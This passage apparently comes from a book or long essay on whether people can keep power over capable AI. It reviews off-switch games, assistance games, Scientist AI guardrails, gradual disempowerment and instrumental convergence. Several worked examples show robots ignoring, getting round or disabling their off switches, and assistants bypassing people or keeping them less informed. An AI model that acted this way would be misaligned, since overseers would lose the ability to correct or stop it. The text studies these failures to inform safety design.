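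Russell lists several results about such robots. Under certain assumptions about the prior, a robot that solves the game does the human no harm on average. It tends not to change parts of the world when it lacks information about their value to her. Even a robot with no information about her preferences will do things that give her more options.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used the model to study whether a machine would let people turn it off. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the human would value it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off.

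Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to her and 0.4 to its being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If she judges perfectly, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot waits because she knows something it doesn't. It treats her reaching for the switch as evidence that the action is bad, but a power cut caused by lightning would not be evidence either way.

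Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human judges perfectly, waiting for the human's decision is never the worse choice for the robot, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This answers the claim that any machine with a goal must resist being switched off.

Real people make mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot's probability *p* that the action is good is above one half, acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*). The robot therefore defers to her only if *e* is below 1 − *p*, meaning that she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

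| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Human error rate above which it won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Sometimes people would want a machine not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. But a superintelligence might consider any adult nearly as unfit to use an off switch as the toddler.

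The example makes deference look more fragile than it has to be, because the good and bad outcomes are the same size. Suppose the robot is 95 percent sure that the action is good, but a bad outcome is worth −1,000 instead of −10. Acting unasked is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so the robot would rather switch itself off, however unreliable the human is. It would prefer acting unasked to switching off only if it were about 99 percent sure. A machine that gives great weight to possible disasters therefore stays cautious until it is more certain.

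Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, someone who chooses wrongly 12 percent of the time when 10 is at stake would do so only about once in 22,000 times when 50 is at stake. That seems reasonable for deciding whether to step in front of a bus, but much less so for approving a new kind of power station, where people may judge badly even though a lot depends on it.

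Engineers might try to keep a machine deferential by making it less sure of what its user wants than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the machine less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A robot with 50 possible plans and little idea which its user would like may never propose a good one.

### When the machine becomes sure

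The robot waits because it can learn from the human, so it has less reason to wait as it becomes surer of what she wants. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. In the example, waiting is better than acting by 10(1 − *p* − *e*), where *p* is the robot's confidence and *e* is the human's error rate. If she errs 2 percent of the time, the advantage is 3.8 when the robot is 60 percent sure and zero when it is 98 percent sure. Above 98 percent, the robot does better by ignoring the switch. A more capable machine would probably learn her preferences faster, so it might stop deferring sooner.

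Ignoring a shutdown command is not obviously a fault. If the robot is right 99 percent of the time and the human 98 percent, she gets slightly better results when it overrules her. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether ignoring a mistaken shutdown command is a feature or a bug, but doesn't take a side. It is a feature if the machine's confidence is justified. But a machine with unjustified confidence also ignores the switch, and people want a switch mainly to stop that kind of machine.

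*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) proposes machines that shut down on request in specified circumstances, since the desirable behaviour may depend on the circumstances. This deals with the toddler case, but it would give people control only if somebody other than the machine decided whether the circumstances applied.

Russell's work suggests some replies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knows exactly what the human wants may lack some fact about the world that she has, and may be about to do something she knows would be disastrous. This is a good reason for today's machines to wait, but a weaker one for a superintelligence that knows more than she does about almost everything. Russell has also said that machines will never know exactly what people want. But even without knowing that, a machine will stop deferring as soon as it thinks it is less likely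 to be wrong than the human is.

A better reply may be that people change their minds. Old evidence about the farmer's wishes goes out of date, so the machine continues to have something to learn from her. How much this helps depends on whether her wishes change unpredictably.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their result also depends on her decision being the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A robot that was unsure what she wanted, but could find out by reading her letters, might still escape her control by disabling the switch before it read them and decided whether to act.

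### Starting from wrong beliefs

So far the machine's beliefs have been sensible, but Bayes' rule can't correct every bad prior. If the machine's prior gives zero probability to the farmer wanting a dry field, no amount of wheat seed will raise that probability.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error makes a robot ignore human advice. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. Both values are equally likely, and only the human knows which is correct. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code, which makes the risky action appear to be worth either 2 or 54. A faulty robot therefore prefers the risky action in both cases, whatever the human advises. In one game in 20, the robot is faulty and the risky action is worth −50. Averaged over all games, these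 cases cause a loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the 2 that a game can yield at best.

Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. The robot is uncertain about what the human wants, as Russell's approach requires, but nothing it could learn about those preferences would reveal the error.

Carey next considered a robot whose code made it shut down automatically when its human ordered it to. She can then ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that starts on the risky one, which gives her 0.9 on average. This works only if the robot can't get round the switch, and the faulty robot did so when Carey gave it a way. A large reward for shutting down made even a sound robot shut down when the human didn't want it to. Carey also tried rewarding the robot just enough to make it indifferent to shutdown, but it still avoided the switch for a trivial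 gain.

Carey concluded that an off switch shouldn't depend on everything else in the system being right. He wanted a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, attached to a machine with no incentive to remove it. Such a module would suit the proof-checking methods that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the assistance-game framework, so he was arguing for adding to Russell's approach rather than abandoning it.

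A robot can also be impossible to correct even when its code has no errors. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. At one stage, placing a block at the side is the only sensible move for the shape she wants, while the side and the top are equally good for the other shape. The robot assumes she would always choose the side if she wanted the first shape, and would choose it half the time if she wanted the other. If it starts out 30 percent sure of her shape and she chooses the side, its belief rises only to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.35), or about 46 percent, so it completes the wrong shape. If the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, no move of hers can prevent this.

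The robot fails because it assumes she builds as if she were alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that expects her to choose moves partly to inform it. It then reads the block at the side as a message, and she can correct it whatever it believed beforehand. They prove this works in a special class of games in which a single move can reveal the goal. In general, finding the best strategies still takes too much computation to be practical.

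### Machines that know things people don't

The original off-switch game gives the human all the information she needs to judge the robot's plan. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. Russell was a co-author. In their main example, an assistant has some computer code that will delete files for the human. The code is equally likely to suit the old or the new version of her operating system. She knows which version she has, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. Running it has these values:

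| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to refuse when she has the old version and agree when she has the new one. The average payoff over the four equally likely cases is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs the old kind of code without asking and asks only about the new kind. She then knows that any code she is asked about is the new kind, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So the assistant sometimes bypasses her even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

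The assistant could solve this by telling her which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant able to pass on everything it has observed can always defer without any loss. In this example one word is enough, but a superintelligence might know far more than she could take in. More limited improvements can make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the example, it asked less often once she knew more about her own computer. In other cases, the same happened when the assistant could send a few more messages.

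Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant that already knows everything the human knows never needs to defer to her. A superintelligence might know nearly every fact she knows, so it would mainly have her preferences left to learn from her.

These policies give her the best average result, but Garber and colleagues warn that the numbers may leave out some of what she cares about, in which case maximising them could be bad for her. This is a milder form of King Midas's problem. They also find that if she doesn't think about what the assistant's question implies, extra information can lead her to worse decisions. An assistant could then have a reason to keep her less informed, which would make it harder for her to notice when she ought to stop it.

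Russell says that machines in such games don't do what he did as a child, when he tidied his room by shoving everything under the bed, but that they can fail in other ways that designers have to watch for.

### Irrational, changeable and conflicting wishes

People don't always do what would get them what they want. A machine that assumed a chess player was perfectly rational might conclude from his loss that he had wanted to lose. Russell argues that machines must model how people actually think, including their limited foresight. This is sensible but hard, because the same behaviour can come from different wishes. Someone who eats cake after swearing off it may be weak-willed, or he may have decided that the diet wasn't worth it. Locking the cupboard would help him if he still wanted to diet, but would otherwise be coercive.

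People's wishes also change, and Russell asks whether a machine in 2022 should serve a person as she is then or as she will be in 2035. Worse, the machine might change her wishes itself. In the off-switch example, waiting for her honest verdict is worth 6, but if the robot could persuade her to like the action whatever it was, and the score counted her new opinion, it would get 10. Designers could count only her original wishes, but the machine would then ignore her when she changed her mind for good reasons. Russell calls this one of the major philosophical problems for his approach and says researchers are making some progress in understanding it.

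The basic game has one human, but in reality there are billions of people, and they disagree. Suppose flooding a valley would be worth 10 to each of two villages and −15 to a third. A machine that adds up the values will flood the valley, and so will one that takes a vote. The third village will have no power over the machine, even though the machine is serving people as a whole. Adding up values also requires comparing how strongly different people want things and deciding whether an evil person's wishes should count. Russell treats these as open research problems in economics and moral philosophy.

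There will also be many machines. Russell expects that if they all played assistance games, they would cooperate to help people, but he said in 2024 that nobody had yet properly stated or proved this.

### From toy games to Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when the human had few possible goals, usually fewer than 20. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps a player build a house from blocks in the computer game Minecraft. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, and the assistant isn't told which one the player wants. Russell was again a co-author.

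The researchers first tried ordinary reinforcement learning. The assistant learned mainly that placing a block was usually a mistake, so it did almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. A neural network predicts what the player wants and will do next, and the program uses those predictions to search through possible sequences of moves.

With a simulated player, AssistanceZero built about 26 percent of the house, and the number of actions the player took fell from 245 to 179. An assistant that had learned by imitating a human expert built about 3 percent. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. The players were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the player broke a block or two, it would remove the other extra blocks.

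This is good evidence that assistance games can work with an enormous number of possible goals. It is weaker evidence about control, because Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much the assistant helped, and a Minecraft assistant has little to gain by resisting correction. The assistant also depended on a model of how people play, which they based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. Modelling how people behave outside the game would be far harder.

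A designer could easily spoil the assistant's incentives. In their experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues tried to make training easier by rewarding an assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They noted that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the player from building so that it could place more blocks.

Leading language models aren't trained through assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues object that the dominant method, which relies on people's ratings of a model's answers, lets the model earn high ratings by fooling the raters. They sketch how developers could train a chatbot through an assistance game instead. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the chatbot had completed it. The chatbot would then have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear. They leave this for future work.

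*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has since adapted assistance games to language-model assistants that can ask such questions. In its tests, the assistant's internal model of the user differs from the simulated user, which is more realistic than giving the assistant a perfect model. Either the assistant or the user can end the conversation. This is progress towards machines that check what people want, but asking a user which file she meant is still far from letting her overrule a superintelligence. In 2024 Russell said he was not ready to tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy one of his machines instead.

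### Whether people would hold power or only be well served

Suppose all of this worked, and machines far more capable than people played assistance games perfectly. We can judge how much power people would have by Dahl's measure, which depends on how much difference an order makes. In the off-switch example, she can stop the robot while it is 60 percent sure of the action and she rarely makes mistakes. But she has this power only while the robot expects her to use it well. Once it is surer of the action than of her judgement, it no longer waits for her, and her power over the action is zero.

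Feaver's generals must obey civilians even when the civilians are wrong. An assistance game gives people no right to be obeyed when they are wrong, unless being in charge is one of the things they want. People may well want that, which is probably the best defence of Russell's approach. Suppose the robot is 95 percent sure that its action is good, but acting without asking reduces the outcome's value to her by 3 either way, because she hates being bypassed. Acting at once is then worth 6 instead of 9, and the robot will wait for her unless she errs more than 35 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if she didn't mind being bypassed. If people cared enough about staying in charge, and machines knew it, machines might almost always defer to them.

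But the machine would still estimate how much she cared. It might decide that she would get over being bypassed. If her objection was to finding out, it might not tell her. By Pettit's standard she would be living under a kindly master, even if the machine never misjudged her.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) instead proposes an assistant that doesn't try to guess what a person wants. When helping a programmer, it writes only the easily predictable parts of the code and leaves the important design decisions to her. This assistant gives her more choices and keeps her in the habit of making them, unlike one that does everything she wants. She can do more with its help, but that doesn't necessarily give her power over it.

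A person has power over a machine only if it will stop even when it is sure that she is wrong. Carey's separate shutdown module is meant to ensure this, provided the machine can't get round it. Russell doesn't rely on deference alone either. In 2024 he suggested that regulators might require AI systems to carry an unremovable detector for certain forbidden actions, with an off switch as a backup.

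## Keeping power by limiting what machines decide

Some researchers reject Russell's premise that machines more intelligent than people will also be more powerful. They think people could live with very capable machines without having to rule them, as long as people don't give the machines much to decide. One way is to build machines that only answer questions. Another is to let machines act only within limits that companies, courts and regulators can enforce.

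### Machines that predict but do not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing any goal in it. It would combine a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely each answer to a question is.

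Suppose the farmer asks whether opening a sluice will flood her lower field. The world model gives a probability of 70 percent to the theory that the snow upstream has already melted, in which case the chance of a flood is 5 percent. It gives 30 percent to the theory that the snow hasn't melted, in which case the chance is 60 percent. The system answers 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 60 = 21.5 percent. If it had used only the more likely theory, it would have answered 5 percent, and she might have opened the sluice and lost her wheat.

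Language models learn to imitate what people write, whereas a Scientist AI would try to explain why they wrote it. If a dealer writes that a car has never been in a crash, a language model learns to produce similar sentences. A Scientist AI would consider that he may have written it to sell the car. Bengio and colleagues hope this would make its answers honest. They also think it could predict how a deceptive agent behaves without becoming one.

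They suggest three uses. Scientists could use the system to form hypotheses and design experiments. AI researchers could use it to work out how to build even more capable systems safely. It could also serve as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action will do harm and blocking the action if that probability is above a limit people have set.

A system that only makes predictions can still affect the world, because people act on them. A forecast that one candidate will win an election might help her win. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose having the system predict what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence. This removes any reason for the system to choose a prediction for its effects, but it could make some forecasts less useful. A forecast that a road will be empty, for example, would be wrong if thousands of drivers read it and took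 that road.

Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to become safer as it gets more computing power, because its training would have a single best solution and more computing power would bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with experiments in which current systems became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power. The difference would be very valuable if it held in practice, but in 2025 they published a research plan, not a working system.

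### Turning a predictor into an agent

Users could, however, easily turn such a system into an agent. An investor could write a short program that lists 1,000 things he might do today and asks the Scientist AI which is most likely to make him rich. The program does whatever ranks highest, reports the result and asks again the next day. The Scientist AI still has no goal, but the combination pursues money, and it gets better at this as the predictions improve. The developers could refuse to answer such questions, but they would then be relying on controlling users as well as on the system's design.

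Agents are also likely to sell better. A traveller would usually pay more for a system that rebooks a cancelled flight than for one that estimates which airline is most likely to have a seat. Bengio and colleagues recognise that the leading companies are concentrating on agents, and that some operators might knowingly release dangerous ones for profit. They intend the guardrail partly for the case where people build agents despite their advice.

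Setting the guardrail's limit would be difficult. Suppose it allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. If an agent takes a million actions just under that limit, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent. The limit would have to account for the total number of actions by all agents. A capable agent might also look for actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates.

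People could lose power even to a machine that never acts. A government could come to rely on a Scientist AI the way Dahl's company president relied on his head of sales. If the system is nearly always right, ministers will have little reason to reject its answers, and voters may blame them when they do. A Scientist AI would remove the danger of a machine with aims of its own, but to keep power, people would still have to make the decisions themselves.

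### AI as normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that its power has to increase too. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They want to prevent AI systems from gaining power, whereas people who worry about superintelligence usually assume that very capable systems will gain it and try to make sure they use it well.

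They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They think AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than those people. They admit that chess is an exception, since a person with a chess program can hardly do better than to play the moves it suggests. But they think few real tasks are like chess. They predict, for instance, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. This matters because if running a company turned out to be like chess, a manager with an AI system could do no better than to let it decide.

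They next argue that adoption is slow. After Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they are likely to commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods.

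Organisations have good reasons to be careful about what they let machines decide. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help in catching infections that doctors haven't yet noticed.

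Narayanan and Kapoor think that if a person had to approve everything a machine does, the person would end up approving things without checking them, or a less careful competitor would win. They prefer safeguards that engineers already use in other fields. Auditors can test a system before and during its use. A circuit breaker can halt it automatically when something unusual happens, as on stock exchanges after the "Flash Crash" of 2010. Under the principle of "least privilege", a system gets only the access it needs for its task. The farmer would apply this principle by keeping her valve off the machine's network.

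In a guide published in September 2025 on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard. They expect people to trust a system with large tasks only after it has done small ones well. If a robot shoplifts because its owner asked for paperclips as quickly as possible, nobody will put it in charge of a factory. This argument is convincing for a stupid robot, but a cleverer one might behave well until it had the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that possibility as an engineering problem. They may be right, but that depends on how real systems behave during tests and afterwards.

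### What the adoption figures measure

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. They write in their 2025 guide that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

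Those figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, but later evidence about jobs points the same way. Willison (2026) quotes a June 2026 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor say there is now enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches some threshold of capability. They base this on software engineering, where few regulations stand in the way. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has 55 percent more radiologists than when Hinton declared that people should stop training them, a prediction he has since withdrawn. *At a glance*, a list of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, includes one from August 2026 whose title says that AI agents "can't yet do open-ended AI research".

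This is good evidence against sudden mass unemployment, but weaker evidence about power. Suppose a software engineer used to review 10 changes to a program in an eight-hour day, or one every 48 minutes. AI agents now write 200 changes a day, leaving her less than two and a half minutes for each. She still has her job, so the employment figures haven't changed, but she can no longer understand most of what she approves.

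Work hours can mislead in the same way because they count only the time people spend using AI. An agent that works all night while its owner sleeps adds nothing to the total. To test whether people are keeping power, researchers would need to know how many important decisions take effect without anyone who understands them and could stop them. That number could be small or large even when redundancies are few and usage is low.

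*AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, AI may not be a normal technology. That is correct, and Narayanan and Kapoor claim less about the distant future than their title suggests. They describe a world with far more advanced AI than today's, and say they don't know what comes after it. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. Russell asks about keeping power forever, while Narayanan and Kapoor offer reasons to expect people to keep it for some decades, which would at least give people more time.

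AI as Normal Technology also leaves out military AI, which it treats as a real concern that needs separate analysis. A footnote says its view is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves, which in 2025 it thought researchers were nowhere close to achieving. By November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer was publicly warning about self-improving AI, so the footnote matters more now.

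### How people might hand power over

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on institutions to limit what machines decide. The main objection is that those institutions may have strong reasons to remove the limits. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if no machine ever tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies, states and cultures mostly serve people fairly well. This is partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them could function without people's work and thought. They think people underestimate the second reason because nobody has ever seen a society where it didn't hold.

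Their example from the economy is coffee. People can buy it because farmers, drivers and baristas supply it, and can afford it because somebody pays them for their own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Companies therefore have to please people as customers and pay them as workers.

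Suppose two firms roast coffee, and each sells a bag for £10 that costs £9.70 to produce. The first firm lets an AI system choose suppliers and set prices without asking anyone, and its cost falls to £9.20. It can then charge £9.50 and still make 30p a bag. At that price the second firm would lose 20p a bag, so its owner has to hand over the same decisions or close, even if she firmly believes that people should make them.

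Similar pressures apply to jobs. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, but training a person takes years. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that don't apply to machines. Once young people expect machines to take over coffee roasting, few will train for it, and a roastery owner who wants to go back to human staff will find it harder to do so.

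People's influence depends on their share of total income as well as on how much they receive. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. If output triples and the workers' share falls to 25 percent, they receive 75, so they are richer but direct a much smaller part of the economy. If their share falls to 5 percent instead, they receive only 15. They may then have to compete with AI companies for land and energy, and could struggle to meet basic needs in a very rich economy. Kulveit and colleagues call the first case relative disempowerment and the second absolute disempowerment.

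The early stages might look reassuring. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task. People who waited for wages to fall before acting would have less time than they thought.

Boycotts and strikes would also become weaker. If households buy 70 percent of what a company sells and a tenth of them boycott it, the company loses 7 percent of its sales. If households buy only 20 percent and other AI-run companies buy the rest, the same boycott loses it 2 percent. A strike achieves little if machines can do the strikers' work. By Dahl's measure, people have lost power over the company, even though every machine in it has done what its owner wanted.

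People might vote for higher taxes on AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that governments extended education and political rights partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that gets its money from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies would have plenty of money to influence it. Culture could change too. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them, but it could survive if machines kept spreading it.

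Machines built to defer to their users wouldn't prevent this. Suppose the coffee firm's system plays Russell's assistance game perfectly with its owner. She wants to stay in business, so it helps her replace her staff. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions isn't enough, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Forgetting how to manage without machines

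Russell's lotus eaters would decline even without competition. He compares them to the people in E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), who live alone in underground rooms where a vast Machine supplies their food, air and conversation. They come to worship the Machine, and no one alive understands how all of it works. When it begins to break down, the apparatus that should repair it is also failing, and they die.

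The users of Forster's Machine lose power without any rebellion by the Machine, because they can no longer do its work or repair it. Russell counts this as a kind of misuse, and he calls the slope towards it "very slippery indeed".

Some of the first direct evidence on whether AI makes people lose skills comes from doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues compared two groups of colonoscopies at four Polish centres. Doctors performed both groups without AI, one in the three months before their centres introduced it and the other in the three months after.

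The study covered 1,443 of these colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of them (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points was statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the study was not randomized, so a change in the mix of patients or the time of year could also explain the drop. The review found no other study that measured the loss of skill directly.

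A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
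|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant gain or loss of skill in either group between the first and last phases.

The Norwegian trial lasted longer and included more colonoscopies, but it doesn't rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error extends to a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The two studies also counted different things, since many adenomas are smaller than 5 millimetres. Together, they leave it uncertain whether a few months with AI weakens this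 skill, and they can't show what would happen to doctors who had used AI for their whole careers.

Hospitals could protect the skill by making doctors work without AI some of the time, but some patients would be worse off. If the Norwegian figures for less experienced doctors are typical, about eight more patients in every 100 would leave with a growth that AI would have helped to find. A hospital manager would find that hard to defend, and harder still as the AI improved. Russell's slippery slope may therefore consist largely of decisions that are each reasonable on their own.

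### Whether people could stop partway

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list slow social harms such as inequality, concentration of power and the decline of democracy among AI's likely effects, but judge such risks "unlikely to be existential". They expect firms that hand over too much control to AI to lose out in the market, because poorly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was careful and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Where markets failed, as with steamboats and meatpacking, regulators eventually made companies bear the cost of the harm they did.

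This reply answers worries about careless delegation well, but it works less well when delegation succeeds. If the AI system at the coffee firm makes fewer mistakes than the owner did, regulators have no accident to investigate and customers have no reason to leave. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that regulation has worked badly for social media, partly because harm is hard to trace to a particular product. A slow loss of influence would be even harder to trace to a product.

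People could also try to own the machines. If every household held an equal share in the AI companies, falling wages would matter much less, because households would still have most of the money to spend. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well on shares or government payments. People can also keep political influence after they stop working, as pensioners do, but other people still staff the courts and tax offices that secure their pensions. If machines did that work too, citizens' shares would be safe only as long as the government chose to respect them.

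*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and similar ones, points out that they all assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That assumption may be wrong. Millions of people who had lost their incomes would still have votes for a while, and they might elect a government that closed data centres, stopping the process partway. But people would have the most power to stop it at the beginning, when wages might still be rising and few would see a reason to.

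Delay would also be dangerous because the more people delegate to machines, the more easily they could suddenly lose control. Machines that already ran a company's computer security wouldn't need to break into its systems if they turned against the company, and machines that ran an army wouldn't need to defeat it.

A rule that applied to every firm would remove the pressure from competitors. If the law required both coffee firms to have a person approve prices and suppliers, neither could undercut the other by leaving the person out. Customers would pay up to 50p more for a bag, which many might think a fair price for keeping people in charge. But the person would need enough time and knowledge to refuse a bad decision, and a foreign firm exempt from the law could still sell its coffee for £9.50.

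## Whether capable machines would resist human control

Russell's argument concerns machines that would disobey people, rather than obedient machines that a coffee firm might let make its decisions. It therefore depends on machines having aims that conflict with people's. Nobody sets out to build a machine that will fight its owner, so anyone who expects a conflict has to explain how it would arise. Russell used to argue that resisting control is useful for almost any goal. More recently he has argued that machines learn to pursue the goals people have, including survival.

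### The same means for different ends

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change, improve themselves and acquire resources, whatever they were built to do. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will appear unless someone specifically counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to survive and gain resources. Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee.

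Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 100 points to the robot, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If it disables the switch, and the time and effort reduce its score by 2, its expected score is 98, so disabling the switch is the better choice. The calculation would be the same for delivering letters or mowing a lawn.

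With other numbers, the robot would leave the switch alone. If the chance of a shutdown is only 1 percent, ignoring the switch is worth 99, while disabling it is worth 100 − 2 = 98. If there is a 20 percent chance that the owner will catch the robot tampering and scrap it, disabling the switch is worth only 0.8 × 100 − 2 = 78. A more capable robot would be harder to catch, so it might tamper where a less capable one with the same goal would not.

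Alexander Turner and co-authors proved a mathematical version of the thesis in 2021. Their theorem is about optimal policies, meaning rules of behaviour that collect the highest possible reward. In a simplified case, a machine that shuts down gets one outcome, while a machine that stays on can choose among three others. If its goal is equally likely to rank any of the four outcomes first, staying on is best for three goals out of four. If staying on offers 99 outcomes instead of three, it is best for 99 goals out of 100. The theorem shows that in environments with symmetries of this kind, the optimal policy for most reward functions keeps more options open.

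Keeping options open is very different from taking over. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagined a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires and asked what rationality alone would make it do. He found that it would lean towards preserving its desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but not towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that these biases at best weakly support a prediction of catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that theorems like Turner's fall well short of showing that machines would disempower humanity.

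Even if most possible goals would give a machine reason to resist shutdown, a trained machine might not resist, because training doesn't pick goals at random. LeCun's claim that machines won't have a survival instinct unless someone builds it in is too strong, because a machine that pursued a goal well enough could resist shutdown without a separate instinct. But engineers could also aim for one of the unusual goals that favour allowing shutdown, though they can choose only the training data and the scoring directly, and not the goal that results.

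### Aims learned from people

Russell's newer argument starts from how developers now train AI systems. Hindustan Times reports him as saying that around 2020, after decades of trying to create rational behaviour, researchers "started just imitating human beings". He calls the results "imitation humans". Sinha, in *‘AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct’*, quotes him as saying that the systems acquire human aims such as survival "for themselves", not to further anyone else's aims.

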